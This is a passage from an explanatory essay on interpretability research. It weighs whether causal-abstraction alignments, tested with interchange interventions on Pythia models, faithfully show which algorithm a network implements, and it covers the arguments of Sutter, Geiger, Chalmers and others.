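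One algorithm that didn't fit copies the first object into a variable and computes everything else in a single step. It scored about 50% with all three kinds of alignment, roughly what guessing would give on a yes-or-no question. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear alignments weren't powerful enough, because the network's hidden states still seem to contain the first object.

In the second task, a language model should continue "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with "Juana". The algorithm has one internal variable, which records the order of the names. Sutter and colleagues tested Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, of which only those with 160 million or more learn the task. With a non-linear alignment, untrained models of every size reached 100% accuracy. The two smallest models did somewhat worse after training than before.

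Despite these scores, the algorithm is not a faithful map of an untrained model. Translating a state into new coordinates and back changes nothing, so the model still fails at the task without interventions. The commuting condition has to cover doing nothing as one of the interventions, which is why the theorem assumes a network that solves the task. The experiments show that a network can get a perfect score on interchange interventions and still fail at the task without them. Anyone reporting such a score should also report how well the network does without interventions.

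### Restricting the alignments

An obvious response is to allow only simple alignments, such as linear ones. This excludes the multiplication example. With a linear alignment, copying part of one run into another changes the sum by a fixed weighted total of the differences between the two inputs, and no such total equals the difference between two products for all inputs. Experiments also give this restriction some support. For the largest Pythia model, an eight-layer non-linear alignment was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model begins to learn the name task only at around step 3,000. Linear alignments improved along with the model's own performance and approached a perfect score only once it was fully trained.

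But linear alignments sometimes scored higher than the model did on the task, so they may also compute part of the answer themselves. They can also miss real structure. Geiger and colleagues mention small networks trained to repeat sequences, which represent a symbol by the direction of a vector and the symbol's position in the sequence by the vector's size, but they say that nobody has found a causal variable with a non-linear representation in a pretrained language model. Whether that is true depends partly on what counts as linear. Some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. Sutter and colleagues cite this as a non-linear representation, while Geiger and colleagues cite the same research as evidence of linear features with more than one dimension.

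One could instead limit how much computation an alignment does. This targets the fault in both the rock and the multiplication example, but it requires choosing a limit, and Sutter and colleagues know of no principled way to trade an alignment's accuracy against its complexity. Researchers faced the same problem with probes, small models trained to read information out of a network, and never settled it. One could also require map variables to be natural latents, though a natural latent can still be a poor guide to interventions.

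### New cases and separate groups

We can also test an alignment on interventions that weren't used to fit it. The rock fails this test as soon as the eighth minute begins. In the language experiments, the alignments worked on new sentences with familiar names, even for untrained models, but accuracy was low when Sutter and colleagues tested them on names that weren't used in training. The alignment had apparently learned facts about particular names, while the algorithm is supposed to work for any name.

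Geiger and colleagues regard such generalisation as the main reason to look for algorithms. If we explain how a child compares a pair of shapes with a pair of faces by saying that she checks each pair and then compares the results, we expect her to cope when arrows replace the faces. They cite research in which finding a causal variable with linear translations helped to predict how a model would handle variants of a task, such as a price given in Turkish lira. Failure on new cases is harder to interpret, because the alignment may have been spurious or the system may use the algorithm only for a narrow range of inputs. If we care only about a fixed list of cases and have tested them all, we have none left to hold out.

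Chalmers's requirement of separate regions is stricter. If we apply it to the network's original units, the multiplication example fails, because the product T needs the units for both a and b, and copying those two from the second run gives 4 + 5 + 3 = 12, not 24. But if we apply it after an unrestricted translation, it excludes almost nothing, because the three new coordinates are formally separate even though each contains the whole input.

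Insisting on the original units also excludes network R, even though a + b is easy to find and change there. Chalmers recognised a similar problem with computers that use virtual memory, where the physical location of a program's variable depends on which space is free. He suggested a two-stage definition, in which the machine implements a more complicated automaton with fixed locations, and a purely mathematical relation connects that automaton to the program. This is close to allowing translations, so we would again have to decide which ones to allow.

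### Faithful relative to what

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem's conclusion. They define implementation relative to a class of translations, such as the linear ones or all of them. They are willing to count even the most contrived translation as an implementation in a minimal sense, because we can use any such translation to control the network in the algorithm's terms. But they deny that every implementation provides a good explanation.

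They illustrate this with two circuits for comparing pairs of bits. The first computes B1, which is 1 if the first pair match, and B2, which is 1 if the second pair match. It outputs 1 if B1 and B2 are equal. The second computes D1, which is the same as B1, and D2, which is the answer computed directly from all four bits. It outputs D2, so D1 has no effect on anything. But if we define B2 as 1 when D1 and D2 are equal, we can translate the second circuit into the first.

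Suppose the bits are 1, 1, 0, 1. The first pair match and the second don't, so both circuits output 0. If we set B1 to 0 in the first circuit, its output becomes 1. If we set D1 to 0 in the second circuit, its output stays at 0. To get the same result there, we must also rewire D2 to output 1 when the second pair differ. So the translation turns an intervention that only sets a value into one that also changes a rule.

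This gives control to someone who can rewire the circuit, but not to someone who can only overwrite values. For an embedded agent, it makes sense to state the class of translations in terms of the interventions the agent can perform and the computation available to it. The multiplication alignment gives perfect control only to someone who has already worked out the answer. Geiger and colleagues note that Sutter and colleagues had great difficulty finding some of the alignments that the theorem guarantees. Stating the class doesn't determine which class is right, but two people who state theirs can tell whether they disagree about the system.

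### Finding an agent inside

The theorem about networks affects claims that a system contains a particular plan, goal or belief. It doesn't affect Kenton and colleagues' test for agents, which checks whether a system adapts its policy and doesn't require an alignment with the system's internal states. Geiger and colleagues compare the theorem with Richens and Everitt's result that sufficiently competent agents must have a causal model of their environment. In both, internal structure follows from good performance, with no restriction on how that structure is encoded. But Richens and Everitt's procedure recovers one particular model, which has to be approximately true, while the theorem lets us find whichever algorithm we name.

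The investor built from plain causes shows what a test of internal structure can add. She invests 1 if her memory of the contract is "double" and 0 if it is "fixed at 1.5". Suppose somebody claims that she works out the payout for investing 0, 0.5 and 1 and picks the amount with the largest net gain. This claim correctly predicts her behaviour under both contracts. To test it, we run her with the fixed contract but copy in the expected payout for investing 0 from a run with the double contract.

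| Investment | Payout if fixed | After copying one value | Net gain after copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

An investor with three separate expectations would now invest 0.5. The rule for her action allows only 0 and 1, so no alignment with her memory can make this prediction true. We can therefore detect a lookup table without trying a new contract. But in a large network, some hidden states would probably lead to an investment of 0.5, and an unrestricted alignment could map the mixed expectations to one of them. The test is then informative only if we restrict the alignment or try contracts that we didn't use to fit it.

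Even with restrictions, a system may implement several automata at once. Chalmers accepts this and suggests ascribing a mind to a system together with one of its automata, so a computer running two sufficiently complex programs could have two minds. Shagrir thinks that simultaneous implementation undermines the claim that implementing the right automaton is enough to have a mind. For a planner predicting a system, two faithful agent maps are no more of a problem than a coarse map and a fine one, provided each gives correct answers within its own query class.

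If we always preferred the most faithful map, we could never say that an agent has a false belief. Suppose a network that compares pairs of objects nearly always gives the right answer, but treats two particular objects as the same when they are different. We would like to say that it mistakenly represents them as the same, but an exact map would contain a variable meaning "the same, or these two particular objects", and that variable is never wrong. As Geiger and colleagues point out, we can speak of a mistake only if we prefer the simpler and slightly less accurate map.
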